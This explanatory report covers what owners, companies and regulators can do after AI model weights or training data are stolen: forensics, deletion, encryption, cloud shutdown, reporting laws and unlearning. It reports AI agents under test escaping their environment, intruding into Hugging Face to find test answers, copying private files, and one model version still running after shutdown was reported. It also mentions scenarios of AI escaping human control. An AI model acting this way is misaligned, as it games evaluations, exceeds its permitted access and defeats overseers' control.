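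Facebook then hired a forensic firm, Stroz Friedberg. Its staff were already at Cambridge Analytica's London office when Britain's data protection regulator asked them to leave. The regulator wanted to protect the evidence for its own investigation, but needed several days to get a search warrant. It eventually took 42 laptops and other computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data. Reading that much data once at 500 megabytes a second takes 16 days, and someone would still have to work out which files came from Facebook.

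In December 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. The company had gone into insolvency in 2018, so hardly anyone was left to carry out the order. Facebook would have had a much better chance of getting the data deleted in early 2016, when Cambridge Analytica was still in business and wanted access to Facebook's advertising system. Facebook could have required an inspection before granting that access, much as UK Biobank now does with universities.

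### What OpenAI did with Hugging Face's data

OpenAI was a far more cooperative holder. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes a later account that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test.

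According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and private files from a cybersecurity benchmark, one of them 731 megabytes. Copies of stolen material ended up on OpenAI's own research systems, in a stranger's account on an outside storage service, on a rented computer, and on public Hugging Face pages. An assurance that OpenAI had deleted the material from its own disks would have covered only some of these copies.

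OpenAI handled the outside account sensibly. It preserved the publicly accessible files before removing them, then searched the copies and found Hugging Face credentials. It contacted Hugging Face the same day and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Deleting the files without preserving them would have destroyed the evidence that connected the two companies' investigations. OpenAI also began rebuilding the affected parts of its own systems, including their storage, which may have destroyed some copies.

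It is less clear what happened to the repositories and benchmark files. OpenAI (2026) described joint forensic work with Hugging Face and outside advisers including CrowdStrike, but neither company seems to have publicly confirmed that OpenAI deleted what its agents took. The public evidence therefore doesn't show even attested deletion, although OpenAI is a known holder that admitted responsibility and was working with the owner. Hugging Face may have received private assurances.

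OpenAI also had a strong legal reason not to delete everything. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general asked it to preserve all material relating to the intrusion and warned that failing to do so could lead to court sanctions. Alabama subpoenaed the company later that month (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*), and California sued it on 16 November (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The stolen files are plausibly evidence in all these proceedings, so OpenAI will probably have to keep a copy for years.

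An organization that means to delete everything can also miss copies. OpenAI tried to shut down the whole family of experimental models behind most of the intrusion, and staff reported this done by 23 July. Six days later, they found another version still running. OpenAI was searching for its own models on its own computers, with help from outside experts and under public scrutiny. A university or small company that certifies the deletion of a dataset it downloaded years ago is likely to miss more.

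An owner in Hugging Face's position can ask the holder to list every place the files went, delete them from its working systems, and leave one encrypted copy with an outside forensic firm, with someone else holding the key. The parties can agree in advance that the firm will destroy this copy when the last case ends and then tell the owner. The owner would still depend on the list being complete, but it would have named people to question and a written account to check against logs.

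## Limiting the harm from copies that remain

An owner who can't reach a copy can sometimes make it less useful. Hugging Face, for example, had replaced two of its stolen credentials before OpenAI contacted it, so copies of those two no longer mattered.

### Passwords and encryption keys

Stolen code and datasets often contain passwords and access keys for other systems, as Cursor's old session records did. To replace one, the owner issues a new credential, switches every program that used the old one to it, disables the old one and checks the logs for any use since the theft. This is the most complete remedy available, because disabling a password makes it useless in every copy at once. Many owners don't do it. The security company GitGuardian reported in 2025 that 70% of the credentials it had found exposed on public GitHub pages in 2022 still worked. Replacing a password also doesn't keep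 out an intruder who has already used it to create another account.

Logins to AI services are sold on a black market. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times story, reports that Google researchers found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, which would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks the account, so closing accounts one at a time may not inconvenience buyers much.

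Encryption can make stolen weights useless. A common method, AES-256, scrambles a file with a key that has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. A computer trying a billion billion keys a second would need about 2 × 10⁵¹ years, on average, to find it. The owner usually keeps the key on a separate server, which releases it only to approved machines. If a thief has copied only the encrypted file, the owner can revoke the key by having the server stop releasing it, and no copy of that file will ever be readable.

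Revoking a key doesn't help if the thief already has it. A model has to be decrypted to run, so an intruder who controls the machine running it may be able to copy the weights from memory without the key. Some recent AI chips reduce this risk by keeping the weights encrypted outside protected hardware and proving to the key server which software they are running. This helps against someone who steals a disk, but less against an insider who can change the approved software. After a theft, the owner should check the key server's log for unexplained key releases.

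The owner has to set all this up before the theft. A sample safety framework on the website of METR, which evaluates AI models, lists encryption as one of its protections for unreleased weights (*safety security framework* (2025)).

### Warnings and better defences

People whose data has leaked can change their passwords, watch their bank accounts and be suspicious of callers who know too much about them. European law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a leak of personal data, and requires it to tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. American states have similar laws. These laws rarely cover stolen weights, which mostly aren't personal data. A warning about stolen weights needs to reach the people the model could be used against.

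If the model is good at finding software flaws, its owner can use the same model as the thief, probably with more computing power. The owner can search widely used software first and report the flaws to its maintainers. Suppose the owner finds 95% of the flaws the thief could find, maintainers fix 90% of those, and 80% of machines get the fixes. About a third of the original exposure would remain, mostly because of slow updates.

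Defenders may also need a version of the model with fewer restrictions. CBS News reports that while Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus misclassified its analysis of the attack as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. A thief with the weights can train the model's refusals away, so an owner that gives defenders only the restricted public version may leave them worse equipped than the thief.

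Defences against biological misuse take longer to build. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile protective equipment, but neither can do much in the week after a theft. A public warning that describes exactly what the model can do also informs people who might misuse it, so the owner should probably brief governments and the most exposed companies privately first.

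### Shutting down a stolen model in the cloud

Most organisations that run large AI models at scale rent the specialised chips they need. O'Brien and colleagues therefore proposed in 2023 that cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon help control models that developers no longer can because they were released, leaked or stolen. The cloud companies would report how much AI computing each customer used, check the identity of large customers and keep a direct line to the police. They might also require customers to register any model they ran at scale. After an incident, the cloud company would find out who had rented the chips and whose model was running on them, then shut the model down.

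O'Brien and colleagues compare this to shutting down the servers behind an illegal drugs site whose owners are anonymous. In both cases the host can act without finding the culprit. The approach may work even better against AI models, because a banned website can move to another ordinary server within hours, whereas AI chips are expensive and fewer companies rent them out.

The weakness of these checks is that a thief can run a stolen model on far fewer chips than would trigger one. One suggested example of a customer worth checking is a new user who rents more than 1,000 chips for three months. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, so it fits on one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. A thief could run 125 such servers without exceeding the threshold, and one may be enough for a hacking group. A smaller model like gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip,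 which a thief could buy instead of renting. Checks at this level would therefore do more to stop a company selling access to a stolen model than to stop a small group from misusing it. A much lower threshold would catch more thieves, but it would also flag many start-ups and university laboratories.

A cloud company also doesn't normally know which model a customer is running. It bills for chip-hours, and the customer may have encrypted the files. It could scan stored files, but this would upset customers with confidential data and miss altered copies. It could also question any chatbot the customer offers to the public, but this carries the risk of false accusations described earlier. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that tracing an incident to a host and verifying what it is running both need more work. Shutdown seems most practical after a tip-off. The cloud company should preserve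 the disks before it closes the account, since they may show where the weights came from and who else received them.

Identity checks fail if the thief uses somebody else's account. According to LB.ua, criminals and state-linked groups have been breaking into companies' cloud servers and installing their own AI models there, at the victim's expense. One case involved a Chinese espionage group. The cloud company's identity check would find a legitimate business, so an unexplained rise in the customer's bill might be a better clue.

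No cloud company can switch off a model that runs in the thief's own data centre. Wasil and colleagues described roughly this situation in 2024. In their scenario, an American developer has paused work on a very powerful model because its safeguards aren't ready. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses them to build still more powerful systems. The state either loses control of these systems or uses them to attack other countries.

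Their paper also describes what the government should do in the first 48 hours if an AI system escapes human control. For stolen weights, it covers detection and prevention but has no comparable response plan. Before a theft, the government could watch for signs of planning, lock down the data centre or disrupt the attacker's operations. Afterwards, Wasil and colleagues say, it would have few options and might need an agreement with everyone who had the weights.

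This is realistic about retrieval but perhaps too pessimistic about the agreement. A state that has stolen a powerful model has its own reasons to keep others from getting it and to avoid losing control of it. The two governments might agree on how to guard the copy and what not to use it for, even if neither believed a promise to delete it.

### What the rules require after a theft

The main rules on this, all from 2025 and 2026, require developers to report some thefts but don't require anyone to look for the copies.

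| Rules | Must a developer report a theft that has hurt nobody? | Deadline for the first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes | 5 days | Voluntary, but linked to binding duties in the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | 72 hours, with a similar 24-hour rule | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

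The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the strictest about stolen weights. A company that signs it must report a theft within five days of learning of it or reasonably suspecting it. The report covers what happened, what the company intends to do and what it thinks the authorities should do. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Companies that haven't signed still have duties under the AI Act, but the European Commission's *Recital 115* is less precise about timing, calling for reports of serious incidents "without undue delay".

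Under the code, an incident can count as "resolved" even if the copies are never retrieved. The company must have taken measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the remaining risks. It could therefore file its final report while the thief still had the weights. This is sensible, since the company might otherwise have to file updates forever.

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The 24-hour rule covers critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk. Read literally, it may not cover a theft that poses such a risk but hasn't yet hurt anyone, unless the theft meets another part of the definition.

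An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, quoted by the National Law Review, covered the theft or accidental release of weights if it provided "demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm". An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced this with California's narrower condition of death or injury, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Failing to report an incident can cost a company up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

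Limiting reports to incidents that have hurt someone saves officials from reading about harmless ones, but a state may then not learn that weights were stolen until it is too late to prepare. A thief may need weeks to get a large model running and learn what it can do, and a warning would be most useful during that time.

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that the law also requires yearly outside audits, which could at least check whether a developer has a plan for responding to a theft. In November, California published recommendations for further laws, including ways for the state to respond to AI emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

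The federal government has done less on this. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told agencies to include AI in their procedures for responding to cyber incidents. In January 2025, the Commerce Department published a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That May, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The government can still use export controls against a particular model, as it did with versions of Mythos in June 2026. Such controls can deter people from sending weights abroad and help the government punish those who do, but they can't bring the weights back.

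Companies' own plans mostly concern prevention. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In its 2025 policy, one of the few to mention the aftermath, Anthropic promises internal procedures for "a security incident involving model weights" but doesn't describe them. Some secrecy makes sense, because a thief could prepare for a response that had been published in detail. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has rehearsed its response or only promised to write one.

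### Deleting models trained on data taken wrongly

The US Federal Trade Commission has sometimes ordered companies to delete both wrongly obtained data and the models trained on it. The best-known examples are its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica and its 2021 order against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without proper consent. The commission gave Everalbum 90 days to delete the models and confirm this in a sworn statement. Later orders against the diet company WW and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required them to delete models or algorithms.

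These orders show that a regulator can demand a model's deletion, but they involved fairly specialised systems, not large language models costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Deletion may also come too late to affect the company much. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said its latest face-recognition model didn't use the customers' photos. A sworn statement that a model was deleted is still only attested deletion, though lying in one is a crime.

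The commission's orders usually last 20 years unless it ends them early. The AI Action Plan called for the commission to review past orders that might unduly burden AI, and in December 2025 it withdrew one against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews. The withdrawal suggests that the commission has become less willing to restrict AI companies, but it is little evidence of how the commission now views model deletion, which the Rytr order hadn't required.

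The commission acts for consumers, so a company whose dataset has been stolen would normally have to sue. A judge in a trade-secret case can forbid the use of anything derived from the stolen files, as Judge Lin did in xAI's case against Li. US copyright law also allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies, and the New York Times sought this for OpenAI's models in 2023. Much depends on whether the model itself counts as a copy. In November 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models were copies, while a London court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. The rulings don't directly contradict each other, because the cases involved different laws and evidence of memorisation.

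### Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest settlement over AI training data did not require Anthropic to change its models. Three authors had sued the company in 2024 for downloading more than seven million pirated copies of books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, so it didn't require the authors' permission. He treated downloading pirated books to build a permanent library as a separate act and ruled that it was not fair use.

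In a September 2025 settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with any copies made from them. It had to do this within 30 days after final judgment, except where it had a legal duty to keep evidence. The settlement didn't require Anthropic to delete or retrain any model.

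The destruction clause did not cover Books3, which Anthropic had also downloaded, because the judge had left that collection out of the class action. It also did not cover the scans Anthropic had made of printed books it bought, because he had ruled that those were lawful. Anthropic did not have to delete its models either, because its liability came from how it had obtained and kept the files, not from training on them. Removing the files therefore addressed the wrong that the judge had identified. An owner who wants a model deleted would need a ruling that the training was unlawful too, or a settlement in which the developer agrees to delete it.

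### Why a model can't simply forget

Deleting a file frees a particular part of a disk, but a training record has no such place in a model. During training, a program shows the model some data, works out how to change each weight to improve the prediction, and makes a small change. Leaving out some details, each step is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · g(xₜ, wₜ),

where wₜ is the list of weights at step t, xₜ is the data used in that step, g is the direction of change and η sets its size. To remove the data used in step 5, it isn't enough to reverse the change made then. Every later change was calculated from weights that step 5 had already altered. The reliable way to get the model that would have existed without the data is to go back to a copy saved before step 5 and repeat everything after it. If the unwanted data is spread throughout the training, this means starting again.

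*Machine Unlearning* (2019), by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, proposed a way to reduce retraining. The developer divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. Removing one record then requires retraining only one of the 20 models. This works well if the developer has kept a doubtful dataset in a single part, but badly if the deletions are scattered. If 158 people withdraw, as happened at UK Biobank, and their records are spread at random, the chance that a given part contains none of them is 0.95¹⁵⁸, or about 0.03%, so the developer would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models. Combining 20 small models also tends to give worse results than training one large one.

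The alternative is to train the finished model a little more so that it stops reproducing the unwanted material. This takes much less computation, but the material may remain in the model even when it no longer appears in the output. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested several such methods. With those designed to preserve the model's general ability, the model kept an average of 21% of the knowledge it was supposed to forget. Compressing the model to four bits per weight raised that to 83%, because the extra training had moved the weights so little that rounding them undid most of the change.

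A developer that hosts its model can also block answers that contain the disputed material. This may satisfy the owner of a few songs, but it doesn't change the weights, and anyone who later stole them could run the model without the filter.

### Whether a stolen model loses its value

The commercial value of a stolen model falls quickly. If it halves every six months, only 6% is left after two years. Free models speed up the decline, as Meta's later releases did with LLaMA, because few people would pay a criminal for an old model when a better one is free. CBS News reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the best closed models overall but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

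The METR sample framework applies similar reasoning to security. Its protections for unreleased weights no longer apply if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This is reasonable if the downloadable model is at least as good at everything that matters, but the unreleased model can be worse overall and still be better at one dangerous task.

A stolen model keeps its dangerous capabilities after better models are released. A model that can help someone make a pathogen today will still be able to in five years, and people will be about as vulnerable as they are now unless someone has developed a vaccine. Its usefulness for hacking declines faster because maintainers fix flaws, though many hospitals and factories run software that is years out of date. The stolen model may even become more dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues point out that new tools and better prompting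 can improve a model after its release, and these work on a stolen copy too. The chips needed to run it will also get cheaper.

Once an equally dangerous model is free to download, the stolen copy adds little to the total risk, though by then many more people have the capability. If developers don't release such models because of the danger, the thief keeps the advantage for longer.

How long stolen training data can do harm depends on what it contains. Passwords lose their value as soon as someone replaces them. Expert answers that cost a company millions of dollars may help a competitor train several generations of models, until the models are better than the experts. Medical records can become more revealing over time, because each new leak of other data can help people identify the patients. A volunteer's genome also contains information about their children.
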